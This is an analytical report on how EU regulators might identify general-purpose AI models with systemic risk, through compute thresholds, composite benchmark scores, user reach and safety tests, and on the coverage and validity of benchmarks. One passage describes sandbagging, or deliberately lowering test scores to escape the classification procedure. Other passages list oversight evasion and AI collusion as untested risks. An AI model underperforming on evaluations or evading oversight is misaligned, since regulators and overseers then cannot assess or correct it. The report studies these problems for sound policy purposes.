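Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendments of July 2026 did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission does not appear to have announced a revised threshold since.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thinks fall below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. It doesn't count fine-tuned versions of a model separately. Its list ends with models from mid-2025, so the current number must be higher. Secondary reports are less reliable. Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor's blog, reported that Epoch's count rose from about 12 to more than 30 within weeks in spring 2026, but most of the models on Epoch's list were already at least a year old by then.

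*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP will rise to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the evaluation unit still had 36 staff, that would be about three to nine models per person. The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has the same problem a few years later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above it. The paper's central projection is about 30 models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with 61 by 2030 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one.

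How far the threshold should move depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch already counts well over 20 models above the European threshold, so on Erben and colleagues' view it should rise. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also supports raising it, because it refers to the most advanced models. GPT-4 is now far behind those models, but its estimated compute is still above the threshold.

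Heim and Koessler give reasons for both raising and lowering the compute threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch that capability. However, better algorithms and cheaper chips also bring smaller companies into scope, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. They would also raise the threshold if experience showed that the models just above it posed little risk.

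Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of the models released. Epoch's projections suggest that a relative threshold might cover a manageable number of models for a regulator. In its central scenario, about 11 notable models would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute in 2030. But a company planning a training run would not know how large its competitors' runs would be, so it would lose some of the legal certainty that made compute attractive as a threshold.

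### Is compute still a useful first filter?

Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and they defend it only as a first filter. They reject estimates of risk, capability evaluations and numbers of users for this step because a regulator could not obtain them early enough. A company that knows its compute in advance can, for instance, protect a model against theft during training.

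Hooker doubts that a compute threshold selects the right models. She points out that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but that these effects appear far below 10²⁵ FLOP. She also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities emerge at which scale, which makes any fixed threshold hard to justify. She notes that Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because a developer can spend as much compute on a small model as on a large one by training it on more data. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited function such thresholds can have.

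Hooker's warning that the relationship would change has largely proved correct. Developers now train models to reason through a problem before answering, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for this reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for the main training run grew four- to fivefold a year. For OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as the main run, but Epoch expected that it could soon account for most training compute. If reasoning training adds more capability per operation, a model below a compute threshold could outperform older models above it. The growth in reasoning training also undermines Heim and Koessler's advice to ignore training after the main run, which was based on fine-tuning usually adding only about 1% to total compute. In 2025, Erben, Heim and colleagues accepted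 that the correlation between the main run's compute and capabilities had weakened.

A compute filter could miss a model like OpenAI's o4-mini. Epoch AI thinks it was probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, yet in OpenAI's own tests it roughly matched the much larger o3 on competition mathematics. The filter would still catch o3, so OpenAI would come to the regulator's attention anyway. A company that makes only small, efficient models would be harder to catch.

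Evidence from open-weight models, which anyone can download, is difficult to interpret. In July 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. It's unclear whether a compute threshold would miss these models without knowing how much compute their developer used. But the short delay is a reason to be cautious about covering only the top 10 or 20 models. A model just outside that group may have skills that were at the frontier half a year earlier, and its developer can't recall it once people have copied it.

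Heim and Koessler's case for compute has held up better on the practical question of what regulators can measure before training. No other measure available at that stage has replaced it, and Erben and colleagues still call it the best available proxy there. Heim and Koessler's argument supports using compute to decide whom to examine, but not treating a model below the threshold as safe.

### Credit ratings as a precedent

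American financial regulators had a similar problem in the 1930s. They wanted to keep banks from holding risky bonds but could not assess thousands of bonds themselves. Private agencies such as Moody's already graded bonds on a simple scale. In 1936 regulators barred banks from buying speculative securities and referred the banks to "recognized rating manuals". In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to help set how much capital brokers had to hold, and named a class of nationally recognised agencies whose ratings counted. The SEC also used ratings in its rules for money market funds, as other regulators did for insurers and pension funds.

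Under these rules, an issuer with a high rating could sell its bonds to institutions that the law barred from buying lower-rated ones, so it would pay for the rating even if investors learned little from it. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls this a "regulatory licence". From the 1970s, issuers rather than investors paid the main agencies, which gave the agencies a reason to give them the ratings they wanted. Banks also learned to design mortgage securities that just met an agency's criteria for the top grade.

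The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Rating agencies had a long record with ordinary corporate bonds but much less experience with these new products, and the rules treated a triple-A rating the same way for both.

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress found that inaccurate credit ratings had contributed significantly to the mismanagement of risk. Section 939A ordered federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their regulations and substitute their own standards of creditworthiness. Congress objected to giving ratings legal force, which had encouraged institutions to rely on a rating instead of examining the security. It did not ban ratings, and investors still use them.

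The parallel with credit ratings is closer for benchmarks and paid evaluators than for compute. Nobody sells a favourable operation count, but under the Illinois law developers will hire their own auditors, much as bond issuers hire rating agencies. Attaching legal consequences to a benchmark score would also give developers a reason to influence the test, though unlike bond issuers, who want high grades, they may want a low score.

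Removing the ratings took years, and the SEC did not finish doing so in its main rule on money market funds until 2015. Bank regulators replaced the ratings for many securities with a general test of whether the issuer had adequate capacity to pay, which leaves more to each bank's judgement. For foreign government debt, they adopted another existing measure, the OECD's country risk classifications for export credits.

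## How would a benchmark score decide a model's legal status?

The EU AI Act lets evaluators use benchmarks to identify high-impact capabilities but gives no rule for combining several. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining a model's results on several public tests into a single score and comparing it with the score of a chosen reference model. A model that scores at least as high as the reference would count as having high-impact capabilities.

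The proposal comes from an external study for the Joint Research Centre and is not Commission policy. No provider's legal status currently depends on the score. The study describes its numerical example as a proof of concept and says that a real implementation would have to be much more rigorous. The example is still useful because it gives enough detail for anyone to repeat the calculation and examine the result.

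### Choosing the tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues look for benchmarks already accepted in the field. They suggest more than 100 paper citations, or regular use by companies to compare frontier models, as simple signs of acceptance, though they concede that these are arbitrary and open to cherry-picking. A benchmark should also measure general capabilities or add a skill that the others leave out. It should not be saturated, which they define as the three best models scoring within one percentage point of the ceiling. Its questions should be public if providers are to test their own models. As a rule of thumb, it should require at most $1,000 to run on a comparable model and at most three days' work from one skilled person.

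They propose six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each;
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels in a collection of maths problems;
- HumanEval, short programming tasks;
- 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which asks an AI agent to fix faults in real software, and in which OpenAI's audit later found many flawed test cases;
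- the "lite" version of MLE-bench, which asks an agent to do machine-learning engineering.

The selection criteria favour familiar and convenient tests, and no criterion concerns harm. HumanEval had 5,561 citations by July 2025, but it only tests whether a model can write short programs. SWE-bench Verified is probably the closest of the six benchmarks to a test of cyberattack ability, but its tasks involve repairing software. None of the six covers pathogens or manipulation.

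Two of the criteria also conflict. Public questions let a provider test its own model, but they can end up in training data, and a model may then score well by remembering the answers. The authors suggest the regulator could keep some test questions hidden to detect this.

### Turning four scores into one

The worked example uses 33 models and only the first four benchmarks, so it includes no agent tasks. Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the scores using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising many measurements with a few numbers.

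Suppose a regulator had only maths and coding scores and plotted each model as a point, with maths on one axis and coding on the other. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, the points form a long, narrow cloud running from the weak models to the strong ones. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component. A model's position along it captures as much of the difference between models as a single number can. The same method works for four benchmarks, which make a cloud in four dimensions. The paper interprets the first component as general capability.

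Before looking for this direction, they standardise the scores. From each model's score on a benchmark, *x*, they subtract the average for all the models, *m*, and divide the result by the spread of the scores, *s*. This stops a benchmark from dominating just because its scores vary more. They then multiply each standardised score by *p*, that benchmark's share in the first component, and add up the results:

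Score = Σ *p* × (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Once the regulator has fixed *p*, *m* and *s*, providers can use a simpler version, shown here with the largest weight first:

Score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The benchmark scores enter as fractions, so 60% is 0.60. The study's first annex confirms this by listing OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.439 on GPQA-diamond, 0.735 on MMLU-Pro, 0.476 on MATH-level-5 and 0.902 on HumanEval. These scores give 0.98, which matches the published 0.99 apart from rounding in the weights. Entering the scores as percentages would give more than 600.

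A score of zero is the average of the 33 models, and a model with perfect marks on all four tests would score 4.90. GPQA-diamond has a large weight because its scores varied less between models. The weights imply a spread of about 15 percentage points, against about 24 for HumanEval, so one extra point on GPQA-diamond sets a model further apart from the others. The large weight doesn't mean that science was considered especially important, since the four benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, with shares between 23% and 26%.

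Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simplified version in which the regulator can weight the benchmarks equally or choose the weights itself. On their data, a plain average of the four fractions puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o as the full formula does.

### A model that passes and fails

Consider an invented model that is weaker than GPT-4o on broad academic knowledge but stronger on science, maths and coding:

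| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o | Weighted | Invented model | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 | 0.60 | 1.56 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 | 0.60 | 1.96 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 1.84 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 | 0.95 | 1.88 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| **Score** | | | **0.98** | | **1.99** |

The invented model's combined score of 1.99 is well above a threshold set at GPT-4o's 0.99, so it would count as having high-impact capabilities. But the proposal also includes a tiered procedure so that providers of weaker models don't have to run the full set of tests. The provider first runs MMLU-Pro, and a model that scores below 65% is not classed as high-impact and needs no further tests. The next step sets minimums of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, and only models that meet these take the remaining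 tests and receive a combined score. The invented model scores 60% on MMLU-Pro, so it would stop at the first step and nobody would calculate its 1.99.

The two procedures disagree because a weighted sum lets a model's strengths make up for a weakness, while a minimum on each test does not. None of the 33 models in the study has such an uneven profile, and all nine at or above the threshold clear the three minimums. The authors call the percentages illustrative. A small model trained mainly on maths and code could still reach the threshold but miss a minimum, and a regulator would then have to choose which result to use.

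The minimums also make it easier to avoid the rule by sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. A developer whose model scores 66% on MMLU-Pro could leave the procedure by lowering that score by a little over one point. The invented model's developer would have to cut its GPQA-diamond result by about 31 points to bring the combined score below 0.99 through that benchmark alone. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect a company's reputation to deter it from publishing poor results. They would also ban training on the test questions and let the regulator's result override the provider's if the regulator got substantially better performance with the same methods.

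### Who chooses the reference model?

The regulator would set the threshold by choosing a reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds. Hobbhahn and colleagues picked GPT-4o arbitrarily, as an illustration for February 2025. They say that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

The choice of reference model matters far more than the details of the formula. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models count as having high-impact capabilities. With o1-preview, an early version of o1 that scores 2.79, only two do, and the hypothetical model at 1.99 no longer qualifies. Principal component analysis can rank the models, but it can't show where in the ranking the most advanced models begin.

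The score and the compute threshold can also give different results. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, but its score of 0.52 is below GPT-4o's.

The authors would update the benchmarks, threshold and test instructions every six months. They expect the threshold to rise as models improve, and some older models would then lose their high-impact status. This follows from the Act's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. But the release of more advanced models doesn't reduce an older model's ability to help an attacker.

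### How stable is the ranking?

The study's second annex tests the method by altering the data and recalculating the ranking. It compares rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The 33 models form 528 pairs, and tau falls a little for each pair that changes order.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the scores gives a tau of 0.97, which means that nine pairs of models changed order. With 5 points of noise, tau is 0.91, or 23 pairs. Removing one of the four benchmarks gives values between 0.91 and 0.93, and removing two gives 0.80 to 0.88. Dropping 20 of the 33 models at random has even less effect, with tau averaging 0.98. The authors conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, although they call the analysis preliminary.

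These results support the ranking as a whole, but a legal threshold also has to classify the few models close to it correctly. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scores 0.94, just below GPT-4o. Noise of 2.5 points on each test would typically move a combined score by about 0.13, so Mistral Large would have roughly a one-in-three chance of crossing a fixed threshold. The regulator could reduce this problem by averaging repeated runs, and the proposal already asks for three runs on three of the four benchmarks.

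Adding random noise also doesn't reproduce a mistake in how someone ran the test. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranks 31st of the 33, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, ranks fifth. The authors explain that R1 kept running out of tokens before answering. Their proposed settings for the question-and-answer tests specify the prompt style and the number of runs but no limit on answer length, so the error could recur. Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, is listed with 73% on MATH-level-5 but 8% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would earn about 10%. The authors filled in a few missing results statistically, which may explain the odd figure.

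### Epoch's index as an alternative

The Epoch Capabilities Index also reduces many benchmark results to one number, and it handles missing scores better. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind the index, and some of its staff helped write the paper, but the index belongs to Epoch.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

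Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability grows. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one. Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores, and sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

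The formula for the Joint Research Centre requires a result on every benchmark, but Epoch's index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, so a few tests that are too easy or too hard don't distort the estimate. It also publishes a 90% interval around each value. The index has no maximum, so a regulator could keep raising a threshold on the same scale.

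An index value would still be awkward to write into law. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's value may shift when new results for other models arrive, because Epoch fits all the data together. A model could therefore cross a legal threshold of, say, 150 even if neither the model nor its test results had changed. A regulator could avoid this by freezing the calculation for six months at a time, as Hobbhahn and colleagues would do with their formula. The choice of tests also affects the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

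An index value has no meaning by itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts it with the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this measure. A regulator could use this relationship to roughly convert an index value into hours of work, but would still need to know how many hours of autonomous work make a model dangerous.

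### From advanced to dangerous

Both composites are reasonable measures of how advanced a model is in general. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories. A model near the top on four tests will therefore probably do well on a fifth. Hobbhahn and colleagues similarly argue that benchmark rankings have "external validity", although the paper they cite for this compares image-recognition datasets. But agreement between benchmarks doesn't show that any of them predicts harm.

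Researchers also disagree about how much a single number leaves out. In the 33-model example, the first component accounts for 69% of the variation in scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same method to a much wider set of benchmarks and finds that the first component accounts for about half. The next component separates out models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one earlier study of language models found three underlying abilities and another found one.

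The post on "Claudiness" gives two possible explanations for the dominant first component. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all, so the scores rise together. The post treats Claude's uneven profile as weak evidence for the second explanation. The difference matters for regulation because a high general score should also indicate hacking skill if there is one underlying ability. If the abilities are separate, a developer could train a model to find software vulnerabilities while its scores on science and maths questions hardly changed.

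Hobbhahn and colleagues do not claim that their score measures danger. They say in their introduction that more capable models may develop abilities that carry systemic risk, but they don't test this. Judging whether the method is suitable for classifying models as carrying systemic risk is also outside their scope. They note that coding benchmarks would not help assess biological capabilities.

It is debatable whether the law requires more than the score. Article 51, read alone, suggests that high-impact capabilities are enough for systemic-risk status. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that they are necessary but not sufficient, because the Act separately defines systemic risk as a risk with a significant impact on the Union market. On the first reading, a score above the threshold would settle a model's status even if nobody had shown that the score tracks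 harm. On the second, the Commission would also need evidence about the risk itself.

A general score can miss a dangerous specialised model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, because it could help with some of the steps that lead to a biological threat. ESM3 works with proteins and doesn't answer exam questions in English, so the four-test formula can't be applied to it. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may get low index values even if they are very capable in their own field.

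More specific indices can fill part of this gap. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index, for which Epoch added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks because the general index contained almost none. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the cyber index than from the general one, though it still measures what models can do in tests.

### Counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a criterion that doesn't depend on capability. The criterion is reach, defined as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot but not those who only read an article it wrote.

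Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. If a model gives slightly slanted answers about politics, the effect on one user may be trivial, but with millions of users it could shift public opinion, even if the model is not near the frontier. They think a model's reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that harms of this kind are almost certainly occurring already.

Under the proposal, providers would report each month how many people had sent a model more than a minimum number of requests. Downloads and internet searches would not work because they measure popularity rather than use. Surveys would not work because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model would also have to report its own users, because the model's provider may count the company as one user even if it serves a million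 people.

The authors expect the duty to report to begin at thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of providers. Reach would count towards systemic risk only when a model had millions of users, far more than the 10,000 registered business users in Annex XIII, which counts firms rather than individuals. They can't be more precise because there is little public information on how many people use each model, so they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds.

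The law gives this criterion mixed support. Röttger and colleagues point to a recital under which a model should be considered to present systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market due to its reach. But the Act's definition limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, which seems to exclude a widely used chatbot with mediocre capabilities. Some of the duties that follow from systemic-risk status are also poorly suited to bias, such as protecting a model against theft, which does not make its answers less slanted.

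### Adding safety tests

Vanschoren, who worked on all three studies, argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk. A model with unremarkable general scores might still help someone carry out a cyberattack. His "dual-trigger" framework would therefore use safety benchmarks, which test for particular harmful behaviours, alongside a capability score like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose.

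It's unclear how the two triggers would work together. Vanschoren says safety benchmarks can identify risky models that are not among the strongest, which suggests failing a safety test could be enough by itself. He also recommends classifying models on a combination of capability and harmful tendencies, which could mean a model must meet both conditions. The early checks in his two-stage procedure cover only manipulation and loss of control. A weak general model that was unusually good at explaining how to grow a pathogen could therefore go untested unless its provider meant it for high-risk uses.

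Capability benchmarks are more mature than safety benchmarks, and some safety scores may partly reflect general capability. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity tests fairly advanced, but says tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Many models fail more than 10% of the prompts in MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, but he doesn't say what failure rate would indicate systemic risk. He would let a multidisciplinary group of experts decide the minimum capability score and the warning signs for manipulation and loss of control.

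## Do the benchmarks cover and measure the named risks?

The EU's Code of Practice names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over an AI system. A benchmark is good evidence about one of these risks only if its questions concern that risk (coverage) and its scores reflect the ability or tendency it claims to measure (construct validity). The best-known public benchmarks have serious problems with both. There is less evidence about specialised tests of dangerous capabilities, because most of the reviews leave them out.

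### Counting the questions

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured coverage in *Bench-2-CoP* by counting benchmark questions. They chose five benchmarks reported in public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, BBQ tests for social stereotypes, TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BIG-Bench Hard and CommonsenseQA mainly test reasoning. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions that did not appear in the documents. The six benchmarks have 194,955 questions in total.

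The Code lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, that can contribute to systemic risk. Prandi and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every question and record which of these 22 features it tested. Experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation also labelled a sample of 597 questions to check the model's labels. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, and is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities, higher than that of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

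For each feature, the table shows the number of questions that test it and their average share of a benchmark's questions. Averaging across benchmarks stops MMLU, which has 59% of the questions, from dominating the shares. The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can test several features.

| Feature | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (make up facts) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
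| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Processing several kinds of media | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Lawlessness | 1,353 | 0.8% |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 | 3.0% |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | 0.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Control of physical systems | 277 | 0.2% |
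| Tool use | 191 | 0.1% |
| Learning new tasks | 169 | 0.1% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Power-seeking | 15 | 0.1% |
| Self-reasoning | 11 | 0.2% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Collusion with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

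Some of the larger counts are misleading. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where the judge treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, even if the model didn't know the answer. MMLU also supplies most of the questions on several kinds of media, but these only describe a diagram or image in words.

Almost all of the count for harmful use of capabilities comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the judge applied this label to 1,852 of 2,500 questions. Prandi and colleagues conclude that the exam gives this risk a very high priority. A labelling error seems more likely, because the exam consists mainly of difficult academic questions and the judge applied the hallucination label to exactly the same number of them.

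The researchers then grouped the features under the four systemic risks, using their own judgement because the Code does not say which features belong to which risk. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2% of the questions, CBRN weapons for 1.7%, cyberattacks for 0.8% and loss of control for 0.4%. The figure for manipulation is so high because it includes hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, directly test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. All but 31 of the 844 questions under loss of control concern misalignment, and most of the misalignment questions ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams.

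A sample of 597 questions would probably include none from categories as rare as hacking or CBRN weapons, so the validation is little evidence of how well Gemini recognises them. But the main finding would hold even if Gemini made large errors. If it had missed nine out of ten hacking questions, the true number would be 310, which is less than 0.2% of the total.

### Was the sample fair?

Prandi and colleagues say they wanted to compare what the Code requires with the evidence that companies commonly publish. They don't claim that other safety tests are lacking, and they know that companies also use specialised, often confidential evaluations by outside organisations such as METR.

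Even for that purpose, their choice of benchmarks is questionable. According to their survey, OpenAI and Anthropic both report biosecurity tests from SecureBio, but the sample leaves these out. It also leaves out coding benchmarks, which the researchers considered to have little direct relevance to safety, although programming skill matters for both cyberattacks and automated AI research. The 115,700 MMLU questions appear to include practice material that comes with the dataset, since the test that companies report has only about 14,000.

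The zeros in the table apply only to these six benchmarks. Companies also run capture-the-flag exercises and simulated network attacks, and Epoch AI found 34 cybersecurity benchmarks for its cyber index.

Counting questions also gives too much weight to exams. An AI agent may take hours to break into a simulated network and seconds to answer an MMLU question, but each would count as one item. Adding 500 simulated break-ins to the 194,955 questions in the six benchmarks would raise the share of hacking questions by only about a quarter of a percentage point, although a regulator would learn far more about hacking from the break-ins than from all the other questions.

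The study shows that a company can't use familiar exam scores to demonstrate that it has assessed the Code's four risks. Prandi and colleagues similarly conclude that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own. The same limitation applies to the four tests in Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula.

### Known risks and pass rates

Safety tests have coverage gaps too. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% test only for known risks. Of the other 40, 33 search for new examples of a familiar kind of failure, for instance by automatically generating prompts that might get past a model's safeguards. Five test for problems well known in other areas of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two look for risks nobody had anticipated.

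The benchmarks are also narrow in form, since 68% of them test only single exchanges with a model. A criminal can divide a request into many harmless-looking messages, or let an AI agent work through a long task. A model could refuse every prompt in a single-exchange test and still help the criminal in either case.

Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks use the pass or failure rate as their main or only result. On such a benchmark, two models that each fail 2% of the prompts would receive the same score, even if one model's failures were insults and the other's were workable instructions for making a nerve agent. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

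A failure rate also isn't the probability that a model will do harm, because the mix of prompts in a test differs from the mix of requests real users make. Yu and colleagues recommend weighting each failure by its severity and by how often users make that kind of request. They coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative trends.

### How researchers choose the questions

Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark makers define what they measure and choose questions to measure it. They reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 specialists answered 21 questions about each paper.

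About 78% of the papers defined the ability or tendency to be measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no generally accepted definition. Two teams that disagree about whether a harmless model should explain how explosives work may write tests that reward opposite answers.

Bean and colleagues report that 27% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, which means choosing questions because they are easy to obtain. The true figure may be about 39%, because elsewhere in the paper they say that 12.3% relied on convenience sampling exclusively and "another 27.0%" used it in part.

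Benchmarks that reuse questions written for another purpose can misrepresent a model's ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on AIME but fail with larger numbers. A test of biological risk that reuses university exam questions could have a similar problem, because exams mostly test textbook knowledge, but somebody trying to make a pathogen may need help with an experiment that keeps failing.

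The review also found that 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and that 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. A benchmark without such evidence isn't necessarily bad. The percentages are approximate, since agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.52) on the 46 papers that a second reviewer checked. The review covers conference papers, so it may miss tests that AI companies release without peer review, including some tests for dangerous capabilities.

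### Do tests of the same concept agree?

Evaluators need to check a benchmark's scores as well as its paper, because a well-written paper can describe a test that measures the wrong thing. Tests of the same concept should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different concepts should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity).

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They labelled each one with the concept its creators said it measured, such as reasoning or bias, and ran 53 models on the benchmarks. They then excluded eight benchmarks, four because the best models scored hardly better than the median model and four because of problems with the answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two benchmarks'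 rankings of the models, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

The capability benchmarks mostly did not distinguish one capability from another. Two reasoning tests usually ranked the models similarly, but a reasoning test and a knowledge test often agreed just as well. Only summarisation tests produced rankings distinct from those for other capabilities. A regulator who added a reasoning test to a knowledge test would therefore learn little more about which models were ahead.

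Many safety benchmarks with the same label gave inconsistent results. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between such tests were frequently close to zero or negative. A developer's model could therefore appear to be among the least biased or the most biased, depending on which test the developer reported.

Desai and colleagues checked these results using answers to individual questions. They predicted held-out answers in two ways, giving each model either one ability score for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate score for each. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate scores improved the predictions by 0.012 for capability tests that shared a label and by 0.032 for safety tests that did. The paired safety tests therefore had less in common than the paired capability tests, although both differences are small.

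The scoring method also affected the rankings. The tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal used three formats: multiple choice, free answers that had to match a set answer, and free answers judged by a language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When the researchers grouped the tests only by whether they used a language-model judge, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement. Two refusal tests might therefore agree because both use a language-model judge, so an evaluator who wants to show convergent validity should compare tests with different formats.

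Bias tests had a similar problem. Gender bias and racial bias scores from the same benchmark agreed more closely than gender bias scores from two different benchmarks.

The accuracy score on BBQ, one of the best-known bias tests, may mostly measure reasoning ability. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15. Companies often report this score as their only bias result for a new model. BBQ also supplied 96% of the bias questions that Prandi and colleagues counted, so the apparently good coverage of bias depends on this one test.

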